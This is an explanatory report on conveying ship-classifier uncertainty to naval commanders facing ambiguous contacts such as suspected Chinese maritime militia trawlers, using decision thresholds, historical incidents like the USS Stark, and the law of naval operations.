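# Conveying Classifier Uncertainty to Commanders Facing Ambiguous Contacts at Sea

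## Contacts, labels and the people who act on them

Navies and coast guards keep track of the vessels around them, and some now use software to help. A classifier is a model, trained on examples, that assigns a vessel to a class, such as fishing vessel or warship, and gives that class a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 may not mean that the label is almost certainly right, and the officer who must give an order based on it can seldom check. Conveying classifier uncertainty means telling that officer accurately how much doubt there is about the label, because in some waters a wrong label can turn a dispute into an incident.

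The hardest vessels to classify are those whose appearance does not show what they are. In the South China Sea, and lately off Taiwan, a Chinese trawler's crew may be fishing, working for the state, or doing both in the same month.

### From detection to label

A contact is an object at sea that a sensor has detected and someone must identify. Radar often finds it first. A single radar return gives the contact's position, and a series of returns gives a track, from which an operator can read course and speed. Radar works at night and in most weather, but it reveals little about what the object is.

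Ordinary and infrared cameras are better at showing a vessel's type. They show the hull, the deck gear and sometimes a painted name, if the vessel is close enough and the air clear enough. In *Vessel classification for naval operations*, den Hollander, van Rooij and colleagues (2021) treated this as the central difficulty for automatic classification, because early warning requires classifying vessels at long range, where the images are small and poor. They tested neural networks on ship photographs from the large MARVEL collection, after shrinking the pictures and reducing their contrast, and then on several weeks of recordings from Rotterdam harbour in changing weather. Choosing the classes was also difficult, because each had to matter for judging risk and have enough pictures for training.

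Satellites can photograph ships where no patrol ship is near. Commercial images are sharp enough to measure a ship's length, but each one is a snapshot and cannot show what the ship did the following day. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, uses such images to count Chinese vessels at 12 reefs. It looks at each reef about four times a month and estimates the days between by drawing a straight line from one count to the next.

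Unlike all of these, the Automatic Identification System (AIS) depends on the vessel's own crew. Ships above a certain tonnage carry it, and it broadcasts details by radio, including the ship's identity number, speed, course and destination. *Applying Insights on Categorisation, Communication, and Dynamic Decision-Making* (Edmunds, Harris and Osman, 2022) describes Royal Navy operators working mainly from AIS and position data. However, a crew can switch off or falsify the broadcast, and most of the Chinese vessels that AMTI counts do not show up reliably on AIS.

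After the 1991 Gulf War, in which American fire caused 24% of American combat deaths, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined what an operator may infer from a contact's silence. Its report *Who Goes There* (1993) distinguishes cooperative identification, in which a friend answers a query, from noncooperative identification, which relies on what an observer can see or measure. An answer can confirm a friend, but silence does not confirm an enemy, and the Office expected most shooters to hesitate before firing on that basis alone. It recommended using the query to separate friends from unknowns, then searching for enemies among the unknowns by other means. AIS offers weaker assurance than a military query system because anyone can fake it. A vessel may also stop transmitting to conceal itself, because its set has broken down, or because its skipper does not want rivals to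 find a good fishing ground.

The operator uses the sensor data to make two judgements: classification, which is the kind of vessel, and identification, which is its relation to the operator's own forces. Identification ends in an identity label, a standard status that everyone sharing the picture can read. Military symbols show the vessel's type with an icon in the middle and its identity with the frame around it.

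The current US and NATO symbol standards are the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) and NATO's APP-6 symbology (2023). The definitions below come from the previous US edition, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), which took them from STANAG 1241 (NATO, 2005), the agreement on the identities that NATO members use when they exchange tactical information. A newer edition of STANAG 1241 has since replaced the 2005 one.

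| Label | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | Yellow |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behaviour or origin lead the operator to assume a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | The track belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
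| Neutral | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | Red |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

Strictly, "pending" is a holding status rather than an identity. "Hostile" describes a contact and, by definition, does not necessarily imply clearance to engage it. That clearance comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how military units may use force.

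None of the definitions in the table includes a probability. "Potentially hostile" covers both faint suspicion and near-certainty, and a contact's nationality can be enough for it to be labelled this way. Suspect and hostile tracks are both red and differ only in the outline of the frame. The American standard lets a system show civilian vessels in purple unless they are labelled suspect or hostile, so a purple trawler turns red when an operator marks it as suspect.

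Edmunds and colleagues describe four categories that Royal Navy operators use: unknown, neutral, entity of concern (likely to be hostile) and entity of allies. Every new vessel starts as unknown, and it stays or returns there when the information does not pass the threshold for another category. The scheme thus merges what the NATO terms separate as pending and unknown, so an officer who sees "unknown" cannot tell whether nobody has assessed the vessel yet or someone has assessed it carefully and could not decide.

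### Who handles the result

On a Royal Navy ship, junior operators at consoles in the operations room make the first judgement about a contact. They pass it to the Principal Warfare Officer, the watch officer who combines the reports of several operators. That officer passes the combined picture to whoever makes the tactical decision, ultimately the ship's commander, who must weigh the labels against the mission, the distances and the time left. A higher headquarters compares the picture with reports from other units, and a government may have to defend the ship's actions in public.

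Edmunds and colleagues reviewed laboratory studies of how people categorise things, along with a smaller set of defence studies. They concluded that operators at the start of this chain probably rely on a few cues, often ones that worked before, rather than weighing all the information in front of them. Operators also seem prone to look for information that confirms their first guess. The laboratory tasks were much simpler than the work in a warship's operations room, so this is a reasonable expectation more than a measurement. It explains the appeal of a classifier, which can use many cues at once and does not tire.

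A sighting from August 2026 shows how many people can be involved in identifying and responding to one contact. According to Shephard's *Chinese maritime militia puts naval surveillance to the test* (November 2026), a reconnaissance flight by the company Apex Aviation spotted the fishing boat *Minfudingyu* 07902 more than 30 nautical miles off Taiwan's east coast, near a Chinese coast guard cutter and a research vessel. Apex identified it as a militia vessel. A senior Taiwanese official told Reuters that it belonged to the maritime militia of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Taiwan's coast guard had sent a patrol boat to drive it away. In MarineLink's *China Militia Boats Expand 'Battlefield Prep', says Taiwan* (2026), which carries the coast guard's account, the boat is called "a Chinese militia boat" in one paragraph and a "suspected militia fishing boat" in the next.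 Only the word "suspected" marks the identification as uncertain, and a hurried reader would miss it.

Incidents at sea reach foreign ministries quickly, and when tensions are high, even a junior operator's error can require a minister's attention. In September 2026, by the Philippine Coast Guard's account, a Chinese coast guard vessel rammed a Philippine boat near a disputed shoal. China blamed the Philippines. MarineLink's *Chinese Coast Guard Monitors Philippine Vessel Resupplying in South China Sea* (2026) adds that in October Manila summoned the Chinese ambassador over remarks it took as a threat of force.

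### What a maritime militia is

A maritime militia is a body of civilian-looking vessels, often fishing boats, whose crews act under state or military direction. According to *Countering China's Third Sea Force* in The National Interest, several countries, including the United States, have modest versions for work such as evacuations and disaster recovery. China's is by far the largest concern in disputed waters. *How Organized is China's Maritime Militia?* (Luo and Panter, 2021) quotes an official Chinese definition of the country's militia as a whole: "an armed mass organization composed of civilians retaining their regular jobs".

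*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Maritime Militia* (Poling, Mallory and Prétat, 2021) describes two kinds of militia vessel in the South China Sea. Professional militia boats are fishing vessels that their owners build or refit with militia money, with features such as weapons storage and large water cannons. The more numerous kind, the Spratly Backbone Fishing Vessels, are commercial boats that the state recruits through subsidies and are named after the disputed Spratly Islands. They must be at least 35 metres long, though many measure 55 metres or more, and their steel hulls withstand collisions better than fibreglass. One contract from Guangdong Province requires the crew to take part in "sovereignty defense" and to help the armed forces in combat when needed.

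The vessels look like fishing boats mostly because they are fishing boats. Many can catch fish, though the subsidies give their owners little reason to. In the years up to 2019, the largest trawlers could receive up to 24,175 yuan (about $3,700) a day in special fuel subsidies for working in Spratly waters. This was well above their running costs, so an owner could profit without fishing.

Poling and colleagues argue that the militia's resemblance to a fishing fleet also gives Beijing deniability, letting it press its neighbours with few consequences, because a navy that uses force on apparent fishermen looks like the aggressor. The fleet as a whole has become less convincing. AMTI counted a daily average of 241 militia vessels in 2025, up from 232 in 2024, and noted in its 2024 count that most of them now spent their days at anchor inside China's own outposts, where they could hardly pretend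 to fish. A single trawler in open water is still easier to mistake for an ordinary fishing boat.

The definition of a militia boat is in dispute. Martinson, a researcher at the US Naval War College, holds in the 2021 article *No Ordinary Boats* that most if not all of the backbone boats are militia, since their crews are available for state tasks at any time. Mark Valencia, of a Chinese research institute on the South China Sea, replied that a boat is militia only while it carries out such a task and is otherwise an ordinary fishing boat. Under Martinson's definition, militia status is lasting, so an analyst might establish it from documents, although China publishes no roster. Valencia's definition allows a boat's status to change within a day without any visible change in the boat. Anyone who trains a classifier on images of known militia boats is in effect using Martinson's definition.

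### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm, here, is labelling a civilian vessel as militia or hostile. A miss is labelling a militia or hostile vessel as civilian.

The loss of the western Paracel Islands is the standard example of the harm a miss can do. In late 1973, according to Poling and colleagues, Chinese fishing vessels began working around islands held by South Vietnam, raising flags and occupying at least one feature. On 14 January 1974 a South Vietnamese frigate found two of them trying to set up a facility on an unoccupied island and drove them off. When Vietnamese commandos arrived two days later, Chinese forces already held two other islands, and China went on to seize the group. We can only guess whether a correct label in November would have changed the outcome, but the fishing boats were the first visible part of the operation. Militia vessels later harassed the US Navy ship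 *Impeccable* in 2009, played a key role when China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, and supported the placing of an oil rig in Vietnamese-claimed waters in 2014.

A false alarm directs a warship's attention, and possibly its water cannon or guns, at people who are fishing, and gives the other government a legitimate grievance. Poling and colleagues call naval force against ostensible fishing vessels escalatory and impractical. Some of the political harm remains even when the label is right, because photographs still show a warship and a trawler. Chinese militia crews sometimes wear uniforms and serve under direct naval command, but in most cases it is unclear whether they legally count as civilians or combatants.

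Guarding hard against one error tends to produce more of the other. The Office of Technology Assessment described the same trade-off in friendly fire. Stricter checks before shooting reduce friendly-fire losses, but past some point they increase losses to the enemy by more than they save. The Office drew this as a curve without numbers. The balance would be different at a disputed reef in peacetime, where few contacts are about to open fire. The Office also warned against blaming misidentification for all friendly fire. In 58 incidents of direct friendly fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, US Army analysts attributed 26% to target misidentification and 45% to poor coordination, so better labels would not be enough without good communication among the people using them.

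### An invented contact

In an invented example, a patrol ship is tracking a steel-hulled trawler, about 50 metres long, that is loitering near a disputed reef with no AIS signal. The ship's classifier labels the trawler maritime militia, with a score of 0.91.

Each of the observed facts fits a militia boat. AMTI, for instance, counts only hulls between 45 and 65 metres, the usual length of Chinese militia trawlers. But each fact also fits a working trawler whose skipper is waiting for weather or fish, and none shows who directs the crew. The classifier's score adds some evidence, but it is not yet a probability, and how much weight it deserves depends on facts about the classifier and the area that do not appear on the screen.

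The operator has to decide what to tell the commander. If the operator marks the contact suspect, the commander would see a red symbol without the 0.91 or the reasons to doubt it. The operator could instead call out "91 per cent militia", which sounds precise but may be badly wrong. Leaving the contact as unknown would withhold evidence that the commander might need before the trawler moves.

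## How sure a commander must be before each action

The operator's report on the invented trawler should depend on what the commander might do next. At a disputed reef in peacetime, the commander's options, from mildest to most severe, are roughly these: watch and photograph the vessel, hail it by radio, shadow it (follow it at a distance), publicly name it as militia, board it, fire warning shots, and fire to disable it, usually at the engine.

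A needless radio call takes a minute of a fisherman's time, a needless boarding puts armed sailors on a foreign deck, and disabling fire can kill someone. Coast guards therefore tend to escalate one step at a time. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the advocacy group WOLA, describes how US crews usually stop suspected drug smugglers. They hail the boat and order it to stop, and if it runs they may fire warning shots or have a sharpshooter hit the engine. The report quotes two former officers who wrote that US forces had stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way without deliberate loss of life.

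Public naming is hard to place on the ladder. It causes no physical harm, and a government can do it long after the ship has left. But it is harder to reverse than shadowing, which a captain can break off in minutes, because a government cannot quietly withdraw an accusation that another state sent militia.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the vessel is militia. Let F be how much worse the outcome is if the commander acts against a civilian vessel (a false alarm) than if the commander holds back. Let M be how much worse the outcome is if the commander holds back from a militia vessel (a miss) than if the commander acts.

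Acting is a mistake only if the vessel is civilian, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake only if the vessel is militia, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and dividing by F + M gives

p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is enough to judge how many times worse one error is than the other, without putting a dollar value on a diplomatic protest. The costs below are invented, and the last two columns show the average cost of each choice if the probability of militia were 50%.

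| Action | F | M | Threshold | Cost of acting at 50% | Cost of holding back at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Name publicly as militia | 4 | 1 | 80% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Disabling fire | 19 | 1 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Shadowing a real fisherman wastes fuel and annoys a skipper, but ignoring a militia boat might let it land people on the reef unobserved, so M is much larger than F in the first row. A false public accusation embarrasses the government and makes its next true accusation less credible, while keeping quiet for another day does little harm. Disabling fire may kill fishermen, but if the ship holds fire on a militia boat, it can still see and follow the boat.

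### Why one label is not enough

A system that shows only "militia" or "not militia" needs a score threshold, and any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, whether or not the developers had one in mind. A threshold of 50% probability treats the two errors as equally bad, which isn't true for any of the three actions in the table.

Under that cut, a contact with a 30% chance of being militia appears as "not militia", and the ship may sail on, although 30% is three times the threshold for shadowing. A contact at 60% appears as "militia", and a spokesman may announce that it is, although 60% is well below the 80% needed for an announcement. Lowering the cut to 10% would fix the shadowing decision but make the label useless for the other two, because it would cover vessels at both 11% and 99%. Raising it to 95% would leave a vessel at 90% unwatched.

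Four bands (below 10%, 10 to 80%, 80 to 95%, and above 95%) would suit these actions. But the harm from a wrong decision changes with the mission and the political situation, and bands fixed in software would not change with it. The people who train a classifier know about ship images, but not how much diplomatic harm a false accusation would do at a given time. It makes more sense for the classifier to supply the probability and for the chain of command to supply F and M.

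If the trawler's 0.91 were a probability, it would be high enough to justify public naming but too low to justify disabling fire. It is only a score, though, and correcting it for how common militia boats are in the area may change which of these actions is justified.

### The value of another look

Commanders can often put off the decision and gather more evidence. The same arithmetic shows when that is worthwhile.

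Suppose, purely for illustration, that the trawler has an 85% probability of being militia, and that wrongly naming it is four times as bad as wrongly staying silent. If wrongly staying silent counts as a loss of 1, naming it now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 and staying silent 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so a government that had to decide at once should name it. Now suppose a drone could fly past within the hour to look for nets in the water, and would see them behind 60% of civilian trawlers but only 10% of militia boats. There is a 17.5% chance that it sees nets, which would lower the probability of militia to about 49% and make silence the better choice. If it sees none, the probability rises to about 93% and naming remains the better choice. The expected loss averages 0.325 across both results, 0.275 less than naming now, so the flight is worth making if the hour's delay adds a loss of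 less than 0.275.

The same flight has no value for the shadowing decision. Even if the drone sights nets, the probability is still 49%, far above the 10% needed to justify shadowing, so the ship should follow the trawler either way. Following it is also a good way to get another look, which is one more reason to start with the mild actions.

Observing a contact for longer helps only if it could change the observer's mind. The Washington Post (2025) reported that before the first US strike on an alleged drug boat, in September 2025, analysts grew more confident the longer a surveillance aircraft followed the vessel. Their confidence may have been justified, but people who look mainly for confirmation also grow more confident with time, and Edmunds and colleagues suspected that naval operators do this. When an operator asks for ten more minutes, a commander can usefully ask what the operator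 might see that would make the label less likely.

### When waiting is dangerous

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew. The official investigation, since released under a freedom-of-information request (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the watch had tracked the aircraft continuously and assumed it would fly harmlessly by. The crew never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. They had identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what it would do.

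The watch had good reason to think the danger was low. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, Iraq was practically an ally and its aircraft flew over American warships every day. In the previous nine months, Iraq had flown about 330 missions of this kind and struck 40 ships, none of them an American warship. But the watch treated its low estimate of the danger as a reason to do almost nothing.

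At 21:02 the fighter's radar locked on to the *Stark* for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, who was running the watch, for permission to send a standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05 and launched its first missile at 21:07. The *Stark* made its first radio call at about 21:08, and the missile hit at 21:09.

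A radio warning has one of the lowest thresholds. If failing to warn an attacker is 99 times as bad as bothering a friendly pilot, a warning is justified once the chance of an attack reaches 1%. The officer may have been as cautious about making a radio call as one should be about launching a missile. Three days earlier, the destroyer *Coontz* had faced a similar approach. Its crew asked the Iraqi pilot for identification at 39 miles. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. All of those steps were reversible, and the Iraqi pilot never turned towards the ship.

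There is some reason to think a call at 21:03 could have saved the *Stark*, though this is uncertain. According to the Pentagon account in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, the pilot believed the target was inside a zone Iran had declared off limits and concluded it must be Iranian or helping Iran. American tracking data put the ship outside that zone. So the pilot's error was a false alarm, while the frigate's watch made a miss. The pilot inferred whose side the ship was on from its supposed location, and the same reasoning makes a trawler near a disputed reef look like militia.

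A trawler is much slower than a fighter. At 10 knots it takes six minutes to cover a nautical mile, so a patrol ship will usually have time for another look unless the trawler is already close. Acting too early has also killed people. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued the cruiser's captain had lacked the time to resolve every ambiguity.

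### What the law requires

So far p has been the probability that a vessel is militia. For several actions on the ladder, legality depends on a different fact, so even a very good estimate of militia status may be of little use.

A warship does not have to meet any particular standard of proof to watch, hail or follow a foreign vessel on the high seas, but it does to board one. Under Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), unless a treaty gives it further powers, it may board only if it has "reasonable ground for suspecting" that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or certain unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really shares the warship's own. Militia service is not one of these grounds. A silent AIS set does not make a ship stateless, though a refusal to show any flag might raise the suspicion that it is.

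The standard is well below the table's thresholds for naming or firing. Article 110 offsets this with a legal version of F, the compensation due to the ship's owners for any loss if the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify them.

Stronger evidence of state control might weaken the case for boarding. Article 96 gives complete immunity on the high seas to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. Few militia trawlers would qualify, since most are private boats that can also fish. Article 73 lets a coastal state board foreign boats to enforce its fishing laws within its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from shore. There, evidence that the crew are fishing strengthens the case for boarding. At a disputed reef, the two governments may disagree about whose zone it is.

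A commander's right to fire in self-defence depends on the contact's conduct. US forces follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, listed as CJCSI 3121.01B in the Navy training text *Master At Arms*, which define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, including force that directly impedes a unit's mission, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. Neither definition depends on who employs the crew, so an ordinary fisherman who tries to ram a patrol boat may be committing a hostile act, while a militia crew asleep at anchor is not. The threshold for disabling fire in self-defence should therefore apply to the probability of an imminent attack, which militia status raises only a little. According to the Navy's investigators, the *Stark*'s rules already allowed it to defend itself against hostile intent without taking the first hit.

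In an armed conflict a third set of rules takes over. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) covers law enforcement in chapter 3, self-defence in chapter 4 and the law of armed conflict from chapter 5. For war at sea, many lawyers start with the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement by experts that does not itself bind states. Paragraph 47 exempts several kinds of enemy vessel from attack, including small coastal fishing boats. Under paragraph 48, they keep the exemption only while they stick to their normal work, submit to inspection and do not intentionally hamper warships. If it is unclear whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action, paragraph 58 says the commander must presume that it is not.

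This presumption assigns the burden of proof without setting a required probability. It plainly rules out firing at 51% confidence, but commanders and lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether 90% leaves "doubt".

Hague Convention XI of 1907 exempts vessels that fish along the coast from capture until they take any part in hostilities, and its parties promised not to use the boats' harmless appearance for military ends. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's militia exploits the rule that coastal fishing boats lose protection only when an enemy integrates them into its naval force. A 50-metre steel trawler far from port may not count as a small coastal boat, but it would still be a merchant vessel, which the manual allows a commander to attack only if it has become a military objective.

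Allies sailing together may follow different legal rules. Defense One (2023) notes that many NATO states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, while the United States has not and does not accept all of its provisions as binding customary law. It gives the example of an American and a Canadian warship sailing through the Taiwan Strait together. Two captains in such a formation could receive the same probability from a classifier but differ in what the law allows them to do.

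### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The campaign has drawn unusual attention to how sure a government must be about who is on a boat. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 people killed, and at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. The Associated Press put the death toll at 248 or more after a further strike on 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Southern Command, which runs the operation, said that "confirmed intelligence" showed that boat was involved in trafficking, but published no evidence.

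The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Stephen Miller’s hard-line Mexico strategy morphed into deadly boat strikes* (2025), which reprints Washington Post reporting, describes the standard in the military's order as current and former officials explained it. The order requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult men aboard belong to or are affiliated with one of 24 groups that the administration calls designated terrorist organisations, but it does not require positive identification of any individual. It also requires "near certainty" that no women, children or civilians are present. Under President Obama, the guidelines for drone strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the target was a member of a terrorist group. A former military lawyer told the Post that in 2013 this usually took two sources of intelligence.

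The order's two standards are hard to reconcile. A man whom analysts wrongly take for an affiliate is a civilian, so near certainty that no civilians are aboard ought to require near certainty about every man. The first strike killed 11 people. If analysts were 90% sure of each of 11 men, and the errors were independent, the chance of being right about all of them would be only 31%. The errors are surely not independent, since smugglers travel with other smugglers, so the true figure would be higher, but it would still be below 90% unless the men were all affiliates or all innocent together. A loose enough definition of "affiliate" avoids the difficulty because it leaves little doubt that each man qualifies. Isacson and Walsh report that Representative Sara Jacobs, who attended a briefing, said officials described affiliation as reaching up to "three hops" from an actual member of a group.

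Official accounts of the standard have varied. President Trump described the 11 dead as "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The admiral in charge later told lawmakers that one was a member and ten were affiliates. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025) reported that Pentagon briefers told Jacobs they did not need to identify individuals before striking, and that they could not meet the burden of evidence for holding or trying survivors. Some lawmakers concluded that the government needed less evidence to kill a person than to detain one. One official suggested a different explanation, that a trial might expose intelligence sources.

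The Pentagon's spokesman called the Post's reporting inaccurate. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon lawyer, said that reasonable certainty would be "perfectly reasonable" in a real war, but that using it to kill suspected criminals outside one would violate human rights. Many other critics, including Isacson and Walsh, hold that there is no armed conflict with the cartels and that no degree of certainty about smuggling would make the strikes lawful. A writer at Just Security questioned why the military had abandoned its standard procedures for stopping a boat. Finley (2026), in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*, reported that the Defense Department's inspector general would examine whether the strikes followed the established targeting framework.

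The best available error rate comes from ordinary law enforcement. The Coast Guard's acting commandant told Senator Rand Paul that over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five vessels stopped on suspicion of carrying contraband to the United States had none aboard. The military's error rate may differ, because some of those crews may have thrown their cargo overboard and the military may choose its targets more strictly. But experienced people with good intelligence had judged those boats suspicious, and the Coast Guard could correct its mistakes by letting the crew go.

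### The objection that law and escalation are not costs

Many lawyers and officers would resist putting any of this into a formula, because the threshold rule alone would permit any act once the probability was high enough. In the boat strikes, for example, if killing a suspected smuggler is murder, it is still murder however likely it is that he is a smuggler.

A commander has to rule out unlawful actions, such as boarding a trawler merely because it is a militia vessel, before using a probability threshold to help choose among the rest. Some legal standards, such as "reasonable ground", themselves depend on how likely something is, and a well-calibrated probability helps the commander apply them.

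Escalation is harder to account for because nobody can reliably quantify it. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed vessels in confrontations short of war, Baker (2025) argues that escalation at sea may have no predictable structure, partly because states disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. Even a small chance of disaster can greatly change the threshold. Suppose shadowing a civilian trawler carried a 1% chance of a crisis 500 times as bad as the mistake's ordinary consequences. That would add 5 to F and raise the threshold for shadowing from 10% to 40%. A missed militia boat can also start a crisis, which would lower the threshold by an equally uncertain amount.

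Officials can sometimes decide whether to name a vessel publicly without agreeing on exactly how bad each error would be. If they agree only that a false accusation is between two and eight times as bad as a delayed one, the threshold for naming lies between 67% and 89%. A probability of 50% is then too low and 95% is high enough, so they need to settle the ratio more precisely only for vessels within that range.

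Anyone who acts at a probability t behaves as if a false alarm were at most t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss, even if they never state how bad each error is. If the strike planners pick boats about as accurately as the Coast Guard does, they are firing at roughly 80%, which makes sense only if destroying a boat with no drugs aboard is no more than four times as bad as a miss. The Coast Guard could have stopped many of these boats, so a miss here means losing whatever a strike achieves beyond an ordinary seizure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued for the administration that this added benefit is deterrence, because traffickers budget for losing 2% of their cargo to seizures and only blowing up boats will stop them. Isacson and Walsh found that the strikes had had little or no effect on the cocaine trade. If they are right, the harm from a miss is close to zero and the threshold for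 a strike is close to 100%.

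## What the system can claim about a vessel

An officer who sees the label "maritime militia" on the hypothetical trawler could read it in four ways. It could describe the type of vessel, a large steel trawler of the kind militia crews use. It could mean that the classifier has matched the trawler to a specific boat on a list. It could also be a claim about whom the crew serves (attribution) or what they intend to do near the reef.

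An operator can be almost certain of the hull and have no idea about the crew's purpose, so a single score of 0.91 cannot be right for all four claims.

### Hull type and name

A close-range photograph can show what a fishing boat is doing as well as its type, because the fishing gear is visible. According to Poling and colleagues, most Chinese fishing vessels in the Spratlys are either trawlers, which tow nets, or falling-net vessels, which attract fish with bright lights and drop a large net from long arms. A trawler that is not moving cannot be fishing, and neither can a falling-net vessel with its arms folded. The photograph does not show why the crew are not fishing.

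To identify a particular vessel, an observer needs its painted name and number or the identity number it broadcasts on AIS. In spring 2021, about 200 Chinese vessels gathered at Whitsun Reef in the Spratlys. Analysts could count them from satellite images, but Poling and colleagues could identify only a few by remote sensing alone. Philippine patrol photographs revealed 14 militia vessels that the researchers had not known about, and photographs in Vietnamese state media revealed another 10. The researchers made more than 80 further identifications from pictures of AIS data collected ship to ship at the scene.

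Those pictures also showed that the researchers, like most analysts, had been wrong to assume that militia boats usually switch off or fake their AIS. Many were broadcasting, but on weaker "Class B" sets that satellites seldom pick up. So if a satellite service shows no signal from the invented trawler, that is weak evidence of anything. If a patrol ship a few miles away receives nothing, the set is probably off or broken, but that may not be much more common among militia boats than among fishing boats.

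A vessel's name can also be missing or false. A 2021 photograph showed a suspected militia vessel with no name or number on its hull, reportedly because the crew had erased them before a reconnaissance trip. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* describes suspect vessels near Taiwan that go dark, switch names or mask their movements. According to Taipei Times (2025), the study found that 209 vessels showed AIS anomalies in or near military exercise zones, and that one appeared to have used 11 identity numbers and switched between them 1,300 times in a year. A broadcast number that matches a known militia boat is therefore much better evidence when a camera can also read that boat's name on the hull.

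### How researchers decide that a boat is militia

No sensor detects an employer, so researchers infer it. Poling and colleagues published their criteria, six indicators in two grades.

| Evidence | What counts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Official records and media | Chinese-language sources call the boat militia, or show officers or militia leaders visiting it | Primary |
| Behaviour | The boat loiters near disputed reefs without fishing, or joins a known militia deployment | Primary |
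| Company kept | The boat moors in a pattern with known militia boats, or joins state activities such as rescue drills | Supporting |
| Subsidies | The state pays it much more than comparable fishing boats | Supporting |
| Anomalies | Its size, equipment, crew numbers or routes are unusual for a fishing boat | Supporting |
| Ownership | A government body appears in the chain of owners | Supporting |

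Boats that met one primary indicator went on a high-confidence list of 122 vessels, and boats with only supporting indicators went on a medium-confidence list of 52.

The subsidy test depends on the amount, because ordinary boats that fish in the same waters also receive fuel money. The researchers looked for boats that drew the top rate for the 280 days a year that the state requires, a total of 6,769,000 yuan. Crew numbers come from insurance records. A 58-metre falling-net vessel normally needs 15 people, so one that sails with six is probably not planning to fish much. The researchers found no link between the owner and the government for most of the militia boats, so private ownership is little evidence that a boat is not in the militia.

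A patrol ship's crew cannot see any of this paperwork, and an analyst ashore can look it up only after someone has identified the boat. Attribution of a nameless trawler depends on its appearance, its behaviour and the vessels it sails with.

Length is the easiest of these to measure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Among 49 subsidised Spratly boats in one list from Taishan, a city in Guangdong, 38 were at least 55 metres long, nine were 45 to 47 metres and two were 43.2 metres. The invented trawler, at about 50 metres, matches none of them. Taishan is only one home port, and a length estimate from a ship's camera may be several metres out, but "the right size for militia" is still an imprecise description.

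Behaviour provides more of the evidence. Poling and colleagues point out that the boats at Whitsun tied themselves together in rows and stayed for weeks, which would lose a commercial crew money every day. This is strong evidence about the boats as a group. The rule for individual boats was looser. Any boat photographed at Whitsun in 2020 or 2021 qualified for the high-confidence list, even if it was a fishing boat that had anchored there for one night.

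AMTI's *Behind the Curtain* later applied a stricter version to boats from Hainan Province, using four years of AIS data for more than 1,000 fishing vessels. The study marked boats as "likely" militia if they had broadcast from at least one known militia area, and as high confidence if they had been active at several over time. Its Hainan list grew from 69 boats in 2021 to 152, of which 105 were high confidence. Of the 42 boats marked "likely" in 2021, 40 moved up to high confidence and none dropped off. That is encouraging, but both lists rely on where the boats went, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The 152 include three boats that the study never found on AIS but inferred to exist because their hull numbers would fill gaps in a series of known militia boats.

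AMTI's yearly militia counts, such as the daily average of 241 for 2025, rest only on a hull's length and its presence at one of the chosen reefs. AMTI's *All Together Now* explains that other vessels in those waters are rarely between 45 and 65 metres long. Nearly half of the 2025 total was at Mischief and Whitsun reefs. Fiery Cross Reef averaged 32 boats a day in 2024 but had almost none in 2025. A classifier that had learned to associate Fiery Cross with militia would have been out of date within a year.

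In China's state press, *Scripting a false South China Sea drama* (Lu, 2026) called the exercise a strained attempt to turn fishermen's livelihoods into evidence of a threat. As a defence of the whole fleet, this is hard to believe. Poling and colleagues calculated that if all the boats China sends to the Spratlys were really fishing, they would soon exhaust the fishery. But the objection has some force for any single boat, because the satellite count does not identify individual boats.

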